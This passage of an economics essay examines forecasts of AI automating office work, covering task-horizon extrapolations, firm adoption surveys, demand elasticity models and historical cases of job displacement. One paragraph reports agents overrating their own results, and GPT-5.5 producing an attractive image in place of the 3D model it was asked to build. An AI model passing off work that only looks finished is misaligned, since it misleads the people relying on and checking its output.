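Epoch AI, the research group where Brand and Burnham published that review, has tried a more direct test by giving models its own employees' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average against Epoch's grading criteria. A draft that meets about two-thirds of the requirements still needs a person to finish it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2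 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the next versions of both and four other models, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

### Extending the trend to a month of work

People who expect AI to take over office work soon often extend METR's trend into the future. The calculation needs today's horizon, a target and a doubling time:

months needed = doubling time in months × log₂(target ÷ today's horizon)

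Someone who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. To reach that from 16 hours, the longest horizon METR's older test could measure reliably, AI's horizon has to grow 10.4-fold, or 3.4 doublings. That would take about 13 months at four months per doubling, or about 24 months at seven.

The newest figure makes this much shorter. Starting from a 40-hour week, the horizon needs only 2.1 doublings, which would take about seven and a half months at the new pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Counting from November 2026, that would be July 2027.

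This assumes that the 40 hours refer to 50 per cent success, METR's usual headline figure, but few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. Requiring 80 per cent success makes the date much later. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of about 5.5. If the same ratio holds for the newest models, their 80 per cent horizon is a little over seven hours, and they need four and a half doublings to reach a month. If the ratio has widened to ten, they need almost one more doubling.

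Records from inside OpenAI suggest a much lower starting point. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates for research tasks that its staff gave to agents. In October, the agents working without human help finished an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The 50 per cent horizon for this work is therefore about two hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares 80 per cent horizons. Naam uses benchmark scores to reconstruct a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which would make that estimate about 12 minutes. This is plausible, because a logistic curve through the two October success rates gives about 15 minutes.

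| Starting horizon, November 2026 | 167 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months | 167 hours if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 7.3 hours (METR's tasks, 80% success) | March 2028 | July 2029 |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's own research tasks, 80% success) | October 2029 | July 2032 |

The earliest date falls a month before Suleyman's 18-month forecast ends, and the latest falls two years after Amodei's original five-year forecast ends. The starting point affects the date more than the doubling time does. The starting point depends on whose tasks the forecaster uses and how much failure an employer would tolerate.

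### What the dates depend on

A forecaster who treats any of these dates as the month when AI can do office work makes at least six assumptions, some with much better evidence than others.

One assumption is that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep growing at its recent pace. It has so far, and recent forecasts have been too slow. In March 2025 METR expected models to complete week-long tasks within two to four years if the trend held, and on the newest figures they took less than two. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The reported figure is about 40. The growth rate also seems to change little under different statistical assumptions. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take changed the doubling time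 by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a 3.6-month doubling time, an error of that size changes the date at which models reach a given task length by about four months.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a harder problem, which is that multiplying task length by the same factor is not always equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This weakens the historical trend line more than the recent one, because the easier stretch is below 30 minutes, which the best models passed in 2025. There is also reason to expect a slowdown, because developers have recently been expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, from a small base. Once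 it takes up a large share of their computing power, they cannot keep multiplying it at the same rate.

The dates also assume that test tasks resemble jobs, which METR itself rejects. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, without an experienced employee's knowledge of the project, colleagues and client. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer, so length may be a poor guide to difficulty outside fields such as coding.

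Some evidence is more favourable to the forecasters. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* that AI improves gradually across a broad range of tasks, with few sudden jumps in narrow ones. They collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. In a test reported in EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), agents had to handle changing duties and follow an organisation's rules through a simulated nine-hour day. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 per cent. A simulated office has no real clients, but the gap between the best model and the rest suggests that this ability can improve quickly.

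AI also has to become more reliable as tasks get longer, because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, completes a chain of 20 steps only 36 per cent of the time. METR reports that its 50 and 80 per cent horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. It has not measured a 99 per cent horizon, which would take many more tasks, most of them very short. OpenAI's internal success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so better models may not account for all of the rise. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

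Costs must also keep falling, or at least stay below wages. The price per token (a fragment of a word) has fallen. In November Anthropic cut the price of its best public model by a fifth, to $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (Vonk 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). But harder work uses more tokens. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, far more than most office workers earn. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950, against an average value of roughly $600. The real cost was lower, since most attempts stopped short of the limit, but the figures are close enough that price may decide which work AI takes over.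 Kan and colleagues write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

The fastest forecasts rely on AI speeding up its own development. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the gain. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with ever less human help. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that both sides were uncertain how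 to interpret it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and a computer can check the result by timing the program. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, it found a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

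Even if the speed-up is real, forecasters can easily count it twice, because the 3.6-month doubling time already includes any help AI has given so far. Forecasters who shorten it further are assuming that this help will keep growing.

Finally, the white-collar forecasts assume that AI will automate office work before physical work. The main argument for this is that software can practise on a computer millions of times, quickly and cheaply, while a robot has to practise in the real world. The tests described here cannot show whether that order is right, because none involves manual work. They do suggest that AI will not automate all office work at once. On the Remote Labor Index, current models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled professional.

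### What agents do now and what remains hard

AI agents already do a good deal of ordinary office work. They write and test software, fill in forms, update customer records, manage calendars and summarise research. OpenAI markets GPT-6 Astra as the best model at operating a computer. Inside OpenAI, agents succeed without help on 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs for problems, and carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer.

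Work that depends on judgement is harder for AI models. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, a job that METR's researchers do themselves, and the staff considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

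The training method probably explains much of this weakness. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply when success is hard to define or slow to appear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Much senior office work has the same problem, since it may take years to learn whether a hiring decision or a change of strategy was right. If this explanation is correct, AI will take over routine and checkable tasks well before it can replace the people who decide which tasks are worth doing.

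Agents also struggle with specialist graphical software and with checking their own work. The Center for AI Safety found that worker agents overrated their results so much that it added a second agent as a critic. On one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and render a picture of it. It built a malformed model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. An automated judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. The Center's automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 per cent, while human judges put it at 6.25 per cent. For an employer, work that only looks finished can be worse than an obvious failure, because somebody has to check everything.

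Mollick's definition also leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, and he notes that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many. A manager spends much of the day persuading colleagues, settling disputes and answering for other people's mistakes. None of the tests above measures how well AI would do these things.

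## When AI can do a task, does the job disappear?

Most office jobs mix tasks that AI can do with tasks that it cannot. Anyone who expects these jobs to disappear therefore has to explain why employers would use the AI, why the remaining tasks would need fewer people, and why customers would not buy so much more of the cheaper service that the firm still needed its old staff.

### Exposure scores

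Many headlines about the share of jobs at risk are based on exposure scores, and the best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took about 19,000 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of jobs, and had people and an early version of GPT-4 grade them. A task was graded E1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, E2 if that would require extra software built around the model, and E0 if AI would save little time or make the result worse.

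The share of American workers with more than half of their tasks exposed depends on how much an E2 task counts. It is 3 per cent if only E1 tasks count, 19 per cent if an E2 task counts as half a task, and up to 49 per cent if it counts in full. Better-paid jobs tended to score higher. Since 2023 developers have built much of the extra software that E2 tasks need, so the highest figure is probably the closest to the share today.

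None of these percentages is a forecast of job losses, and Eloundou and colleagues did not present them as one. They did not predict adoption or separate tasks that AI would help with from tasks it would take over. A job counts as 100 per cent exposed if AI halves the time each of its tasks takes, even if every task still needs a person. The scores are also flawed. Few of the raters knew the occupations they graded, and barbers came out with fairly high exposure. A deeper problem is that the method treats a job as a sum of separate tasks. Eloundou and colleagues concede that most of the analysis fails if jobs do not divide that way.

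Exposure scores predict an occupation's AI use fairly well but an individual's use poorly. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by economists who survey American workers, compares the scores with the AI use that nearly 14,000 people reported between August 2025 and May 2026. Some scores explain about half of the variation in use between occupations. But the scores implied that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use AI, and only 16.8 per cent did, which the economists attribute to sensitive records. Among special education teachers, 70.9 per cent used it, about twice the predicted rate. Within almost every occupation some workers use AI and others doing similar work do not, and how long a person has been using it matters more than age or education.

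### How many firms use AI, and how much

Recent estimates of the share of firms using AI run from a quarter to more than two-thirds, largely because the surveys count different things. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share that had rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 per cent at the start of November 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Longer comparisons are unsafe because the question has changed twice. The Bureau broadened it in November 2025. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

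Ramp, a corporate card company, counts a customer as using AI in any month it pays for an AI product. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8 per cent of Ramp's customers did so in October. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that this measure misses free tools and AI features inside other software, so it probably understates AI use among Ramp's customers. But those customers are not typical American firms, and the figure for the whole economy is surely lower. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 per cent of firms use AI. Among workers, the survey behind Equitable Growth's column found that 45 per cent use AI, up from 33 per cent in August 2024, while CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports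 about 55 per cent from a Census survey of households.

| Who | Share using AI | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| US employers, November 2026 (Kent Applied) | 25.0% | Any business function, last two weeks |
| US employers with 250 or more staff, October 2026 (Willison) | 40.7% | The same, averaged over six surveys |
| Ramp's business customers, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 56.8% | A payment for AI during the month |
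| Firms in four countries, published February 2026 (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% | An executive reports active use |
| US workers, May 2026 (Equitable Growth) | 45% | Generative AI used for the job |

For job losses, the amount of AI use matters more than the number of users, and use is very uneven. Ramp's median customer spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, or about $196 a year, which is too little to replace anybody. The top 1 per cent spend about $10,200 per employee per month, or more than $122,000 a year, which is as much as a good salary. These firms are mostly start-ups in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

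Few firms say that AI has changed the size of their staff. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports a Census supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026, in which 2.3 per cent of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0 per cent said AI had reduced it, and 95.7 per cent saw no change. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, the answers were almost the same. About a tenth of the firms using AI said it performed a task that an employee used to do. Among those firms, the share saying AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 per cent, which is still only one or two firms in every thousand.

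These answers may miss jobs that were never advertised, because a manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled may not think of that as AI reducing employment. Axios's scenario for mass job loss begins with such vacancies. Using the same data, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that firms using AI in more business functions, and investing more in their operations to do so, were more likely to report job cuts. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no such link after controlling for those two factors. If the pattern is causal, the effects of today's shallow use are a poor guide to those of deeper use. But it may not be causal, since a firm that is reorganising to save money might both buy AI and cut staff. Executives in four countries predicted that AI would cut their firms' employment by only 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expected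 a rise of 0.5 per cent.

### What holds firms back, and for how long

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to using AI for work. Ramp's customers paid about $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 in August (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*), and the average price fell another 21 per cent in October. Prices fell partly because customers chose cheaper models, which are good enough for much office work.

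Liability will probably last longer, because a firm remains answerable for an error whether a person or AI made it. That is one reason workers use AI less than the scores predict for prescribing treatment and checking documents for compliance. A person who has to check everything may also save little time. If an employee needs an hour to write a letter, but 40 minutes to check one that AI drafted in a minute, the firm saves at most a third of the labour.

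Reorganisation is the slowest part. Tabarrok reports that 64 per cent of the firms using AI had changed nothing about the business to use it, and only 15 per cent had built new workflows. Automatic telephone switching equipment existed by the end of the nineteenth century, but the American telephone company AT&T began replacing its operators only in the late 1910s, and the work went on for decades. It was slow because operators dealt with almost every other part of the business, so AT&T had to change those parts too.

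People who expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies point out that firms can use it on the computers they already have, without new wires or factories, and that a supplier can improve the product for every customer overnight. Amodei's forecasts depend on this speed. But Nolan reports that even Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, expects AI to spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume. The economist Ben Moll suspects that people in the industry generalise from their own part of the economy. Coding is unusually easy to hand over to AI, because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

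The Census series gives a rough idea of how fast AI use is spreading. Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, before the latest change of wording, the share of employers using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points, or about 0.7 points a month. At that rate, half of all employers would use it by the end of 2029, just within the five years of Amodei's original forecast, but many of them would be using it for minor tasks such as tidying up emails.

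Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tested whether AI agents have begun to work without supervision. Agents running around the clock would use as many tokens on a Sunday as on a Tuesday. But Sunday's share of Ramp customers' weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which is about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most use. This is good evidence against unattended "software factories" but weaker evidence about customer service, because even an unsupervised chatbot would be busiest when customers are at their desks.

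Change could speed up even if it has been slow so far. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, shows that when the steps of a job depend on one another, automating one step changes the gain from automating the next. A firm may therefore sensibly automate nothing while AI steadily improves, then automate several steps at once. In that case, surveys would show almost no effect on jobs until shortly before a large one.

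### What is left for a person to do

The same model explains why partial automation can make workers more valuable. The economist Michael Kremer first set it out in 1993, and it is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a product's quality depends on the quality of every step, multiplied together.

Suppose a contract goes through five steps, and a lawyer gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. The whole contract is right 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the time. If AI takes over four steps and gets each right 99 per cent of the time, the total rises to 86 per cent. Without AI, raising the lawyer's accuracy on the fifth step from 90 to 95 per cent would add 3.3 percentage points. With AI doing the other four steps, the same improvement adds 4.8 points, so the client has more reason to pay for a good lawyer. If the AI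 got each step right only 70 per cent of the time, the improvement would add just 1.2 points, because the contract would usually be wrong anyway.

Gans and Goldfarb add that a worker relieved of some tasks can use the freed hours to do the others better. Pay can therefore rise under partial automation, and scores that add up the exposed tasks overstate displacement. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei made a related point in May, citing Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the slowest component limits the speed of the whole system. If AI does 90 per cent of a job instantly, the time needed for the remaining tenth limits how much gets done.

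The order of the tasks also matters, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). If AI can do three of a job's six steps, the job's exposure is 50 per cent whatever order they come in. But if the three steps come one after another, an employee can hand them over together and check the result once. If they alternate with human steps, the employee has to brief the AI and check its work three times, which may take more time than the AI saves.

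Whether the worker gains from the higher value of the remaining tasks depends on how many other people could do them. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two jobs that computers changed at the same time. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept the harder work of solving problems. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that took some training, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking shelves.

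| United States, 1980 to 2018 | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting became harder to enter, so fewer people did it, and their pay rose 39 per cent. Almost anyone could now do the inventory clerk's job, and the number of clerks nearly tripled while their pay fell 13 per cent. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations, measuring expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each task description are.

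AI could take over either the routine or the expert part of office work. If it takes over a junior lawyer's document review and leaves lawyers to advise clients, law may come to look like accounting, with fewer and better-paid people. Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that this kind of change "winnows out less expert workers", so beginners would probably lose out. If AI instead supplies the expert judgement and leaves a person to enter the details and reassure the customer, the job survives with lower pay. That would count against the second of the five claims, that jobs disappear, but support the fourth, that income from work falls.

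The argument assumes that whoever does the job must also do all the tasks that remain. Autor and Thompson defend this with the example of travel receipts, which professionals file themselves because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. The assumption is weaker if an AI agent can learn the context, or if a firm can collect the leftover tasks of ten employees and give them to two. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason, that customers did not want much more bookkeeping once it became cheap.

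### How much more would customers buy?

The optimistic answer to that doubt is the Jevons argument that Amodei used in May. Lichtenberg writes that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management calls it the "Jevons employment effect". If AI makes lawyers far more productive, legal services get cheaper, people buy more of them, and the country may need more lawyers. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent.

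Take a service that costs $100 per unit, of which $60 is pay. AI halves the labour each unit needs. To begin with, suppose that the AI costs nothing, wages stay the same and the firm passes on all its savings. The price then falls by $30, or 30 per cent. If e is the elasticity, sales rise to 0.7^(−e) times their old level, and since each unit needs half the labour,

hours worked (as a multiple of the old hours) = 0.5 × 0.7^(−e)

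If e is 0, customers buy no more at the lower price and half the hours disappear. If e is 1, sales rise by 43 per cent, customers spend the same total as before, and hours still fall by 29 per cent. Hours return to their old level only if sales double, which requires an e of about 1.9.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If pay is only 30 per cent of the cost, halving the labour per unit cuts the price by 15 per cent, and employment holds only if e is about 4.3. The required e is the same if pay is 60 per cent of the cost but the firm keeps half the savings as profit. If the AI costs $10 per unit, the price falls by 20 per cent and e has to be about 3.1. If pay is 90 per cent of the cost, an e of 1.2 is enough. The threshold is always above 1 unless pay is the whole cost, because other costs keep the price from falling as fast as the labour per unit.

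An elasticity near 2 is plausible for services that many people want but now go without. Small businesses would like far more custom software than they can afford. Many people with a dispute over rent or wages never hire a lawyer. Most documents are never translated, and most companies analyse only a fraction of their data. Design and video for small firms may be similar. These are judgements, since hardly anyone has measured how demand responds to price cuts this large. The response may also weaken as more of these customers are served.

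Demand for payroll, tax returns, statutory audits, insurance claims and billing queries is much less likely to grow as the work gets cheaper, because it depends on the number of employees, taxpayers, companies and accidents. Many office services are also a small part of another firm's costs, so a carmaker whose audit fee halves will hardly sell more cars. Cheaper work might become more thorough, as when auditors check every transaction instead of a sample, or both sides in a lawsuit file longer arguments. But AI would probably do most of the extra work.

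Employment can grow at firms that adopt AI without growing across the economy. Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, linked Ramp's spending data to employment records for more than 21,000 American firms and found that employment grew by 10 per cent at firms that adopted AI. Growing firms may simply buy more AI, but even if AI caused the growth, some of it could have come from rivals. A law firm that cuts its prices can double its business by taking other firms' clients, even if the country needs no more legal work than before.

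### When no human task is left

The Jevons argument also weakens as AI takes over more of the work. The table uses the same service, where pay is $60 of every $100, and shows total hours as a percentage of their original level for three elasticities.

| Labour still needed per unit | Price | Hours if e = 1 | Hours if e = 1.94 | Hours if e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
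| 50% | $70 | 71 | 100 | 146 |
| 25% | $55 | 45 | 80 | 150 |
| 10% | $46 | 22 | 45 | 103 |
| 5% | $43 | 12 | 26 | 63 |
| 0% | $40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 3, employment in the trade grows by half, peaking when AI does about two-thirds of the labour, and then drops below its starting level once AI does more than about nine-tenths. Amodei's example of a job that is 90 per cent automated therefore works only for services with an elasticity of about 3 or more. If hiring rises while AI does half of a job, that is not evidence that hiring will keep rising as AI does more.

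The last row is zero whatever the elasticity, because the price cannot fall below the $40 of other costs and every extra unit goes to the machine. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) reaches the same result for the whole economy. Automating some steps of a task raises demand for human work as long as other steps still need people, but demand falls once the last step is automated. The "excited" and "alarmed" camps therefore disagree partly about whether any human step will remain. A customer's wish to deal with a person counts as such a step, which makes Altman's remark about answering his own messages somewhat persuasive.

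### Bank tellers, translators and call centres

Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that survived automation. Cash machines took over much of the counting and handing out of money. The economist James Bessen found that between 1988 and 2004 the average American urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent, partly because each was cheaper to run. Together, these changes imply a fall of only about 7 per cent in the number of urban tellers (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches in those years, so cash machines explain only part of the growth. The tellers who stayed spent more of their time selling services and dealing with customers' problems, much as the O-ring model would predict.

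Cash machines automated part of the bank teller's job but left work that only a person in a branch could do. Then banking moved to phones and computers, and banks closed branches. Since about 2010, the number of tellers in the United States has fallen by more than a third. Lichtenberg treats the case as a warning because the later technology removed customers' reason to visit a branch.

Translators have faced machine competition for longer than most office workers. In *Lost in Translation*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American local labour markets with higher and lower use of Google Translate. They estimated that the tool had prevented about 28,000 new translators' jobs between 2010 and 2023, although the occupation still grew. That period mostly predates today's models. In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed its members, and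 36 per cent of the translators who answered said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work were probably more likely to answer.

Demand for translation has been very elastic. People now translate web pages, menus and messages that nobody would have paid a translator to read. Almost none of that work goes to translators, because it falls in the bottom row of the table, where no human task is left. Two kinds of work remain for people. In legal and medical translation, errors have serious consequences and somebody has to sign the result, so expertise should keep its value. For ordinary commercial text, agencies increasingly pay translators to correct a machine's draft, usually at a lower rate than for a fresh translation. This resembles what happened to inventory clerks, except that lower pay has not brought an obvious rise in the number of translators. Many translators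 are freelancers, so their lost commissions do not show up as layoffs.

Call centres should be among the first places where the second claim comes true. The conversations follow patterns, firms already record them, and customers do not make more billing queries just because each one costs less to answer. In October customer support accounted for 13.3 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, up from 0.8 per cent in June, and Kharazian suggests that customer service chatbots are the reason.

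The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found global call centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread, but firms were also moving calls to cheaper countries, which would reduce employment in rich countries first even without AI. Philippine contact centres and related businesses were still adding workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Those businesses also do back-office work, so their growth is consistent with a fall in call centre jobs elsewhere.

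The growth of call-center work in the Philippines has two possible explanations. Chatbots may be taking the simple calls and leaving the difficult ones to people, in which case employers will want skilled agents wherever they are cheapest. Or companies may have moved work there because wages were still below the cost of automating it, in which case the growth will stop when AI becomes cheaper. If the first explanation is right, Philippine agents should each handle fewer and harder calls, and their pay should rise relative to other local office work. If the second is right, their pay and the difficulty of their calls should change little until the contracts end.

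## Would displaced workers find other work?

If the second claim comes true and AI removes a large number of office jobs, the people who held them may still find other work, because the amount of work in an economy is not fixed. When AI halves the labour in the $100 service, its price falls to $70. If customers buy no more of it than before, workers lose $30 of pay, but customers have $30 to spend on something else, such as restaurant meals or home repairs. If 60 per cent of that spending goes to workers, as it does across the economy, it creates $18 of new pay.

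Whether displaced workers end up as well off depends on what their new jobs pay. The lost $30 paid for 45 minutes of work at $40 an hour. If the new jobs pay $24 an hour, the same 45 minutes earns $18, so people work as much as before for 40 per cent less. Critics who accuse the forecasters of the lump-of-labour fallacy are right that the lost hours of work can come back. But the third claim is about comparable work, so counting hours or jobs does not settle it.

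### New work since 1940

People spend some of the money on things that nobody used to sell. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured how much American employment has come from new kinds of work. The Census Bureau uses an index of roughly 35,000 titles to classify the jobs that people describe on its forms, and it adds a title when enough people report a job that the index lacks. The researchers compared successive editions and discarded titles that merely reworded old ones. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Others, such as "sommelier" in 2010, came more from taste and rising incomes than from any invention.

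David Autor and his colleagues estimate that roughly 60 per cent of American workers in 2018, and 74 per cent of professionals, held job titles added to the Census Bureau's list since 1940. The Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so if 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, the method counts 40 per cent of its workers as doing new work. That probably makes the estimate too high. The same researchers later used individual answers to the Bureau's surveys and found 18 per cent of workers in 2011–2023 in jobs introduced since 1970, according to MIT, where Autor works. The two estimates cover different periods, but the gap between them is large. Many new titles are also specialisms within an old trade, such as electricians who install solar panels.

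Automation does not seem to create new jobs to replace the ones it eliminates. Autor and colleagues matched the text of US patents with descriptions of what each occupation produces and the tasks it involves. When inventions improved or extended an occupation's output, employment grew and new job titles appeared, but when inventions took over its tasks, employment fell and no new titles appeared. Job losses from task-replacing inventions have grown since 1980, while gains from output-improving ones have not, though the team warns that its measures are too rough for a firm conclusion. If AI only replaces tasks, new jobs will have to come from something else.

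New work also tends to go to different people from those who lost the old work. *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of two studies, reports that younger and better-educated workers are more likely to do it. Since 1980, Americans without a college education have found new work mainly in low-paid personal and health services. New work can arrive slowly, too. One of the studies traced 6,259 technologies through patents and job advertisements and found that a technology's effect on the labour market peaks 35 years after its introduction. Even if AI eventually creates as many jobs as it destroys, a 45-year-old claims processor may retire before most of the new jobs exist.

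### What displaced workers lose

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania's tax records to study people who had been with an employer for at least six years and left between 1980 and 1986, when the firm was shrinking by 30 per cent or more. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in these people's earnings with changes in the earnings of workers who stayed in one job throughout.

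In 1987 dollars, the group that left at the end of 1981 earned an average of $21,868 a year in 1974–79, $2,804 less than the workers who kept their jobs. By 1986 they were earning $19,759, which was $8,008 less than those workers. The gap had widened by about $5,200, or 24 per cent of their old pay. Across all the groups, the loss five years after leaving was about 25 per cent, with little sign of further recovery. Even people who found a new job in the same industry lost a lot.

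The true average loss may be larger. Jacobson and colleagues left out the quarter of leavers who never reappeared in the state's earnings records, because some had probably moved away. Counting them all as earning nothing would add about 15 percentage points to the loss. On the other hand, workers with this much seniority made up only about 18 per cent of displaced Americans, and western Pennsylvania had double-digit unemployment. The entry-level staff in Amodei's forecast have had less time to build up skills and pay they could lose.

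One reason for the losses is that some skills, such as knowing a firm's products, software and clients, are worth more to that firm than to any other. Long-serving staff may also have earned more than the going rate because of a union, or accepted low pay early on in return for higher pay later. *Sources of displaced workers’ long-term earnings losses* (2020) separates some of these explanations for people who lost jobs in the Great Recession. Most of the loss came from lower hourly pay, and losing the premium that some employers pay all their staff explained only 11 per cent of it. Lost skills, or the loss of a job that suited the person unusually well, probably explain more.

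Import competition from China after 2001 is the best-studied recent case of jobs disappearing quickly. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* estimates that 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs were lost over seven years, a modest number for the US economy. But the losses were concentrated in a few places, which adjusted far more slowly than economists had expected. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the most exposed areas still had lower employment and income per head in 2019, nine years after the shock had levelled off.

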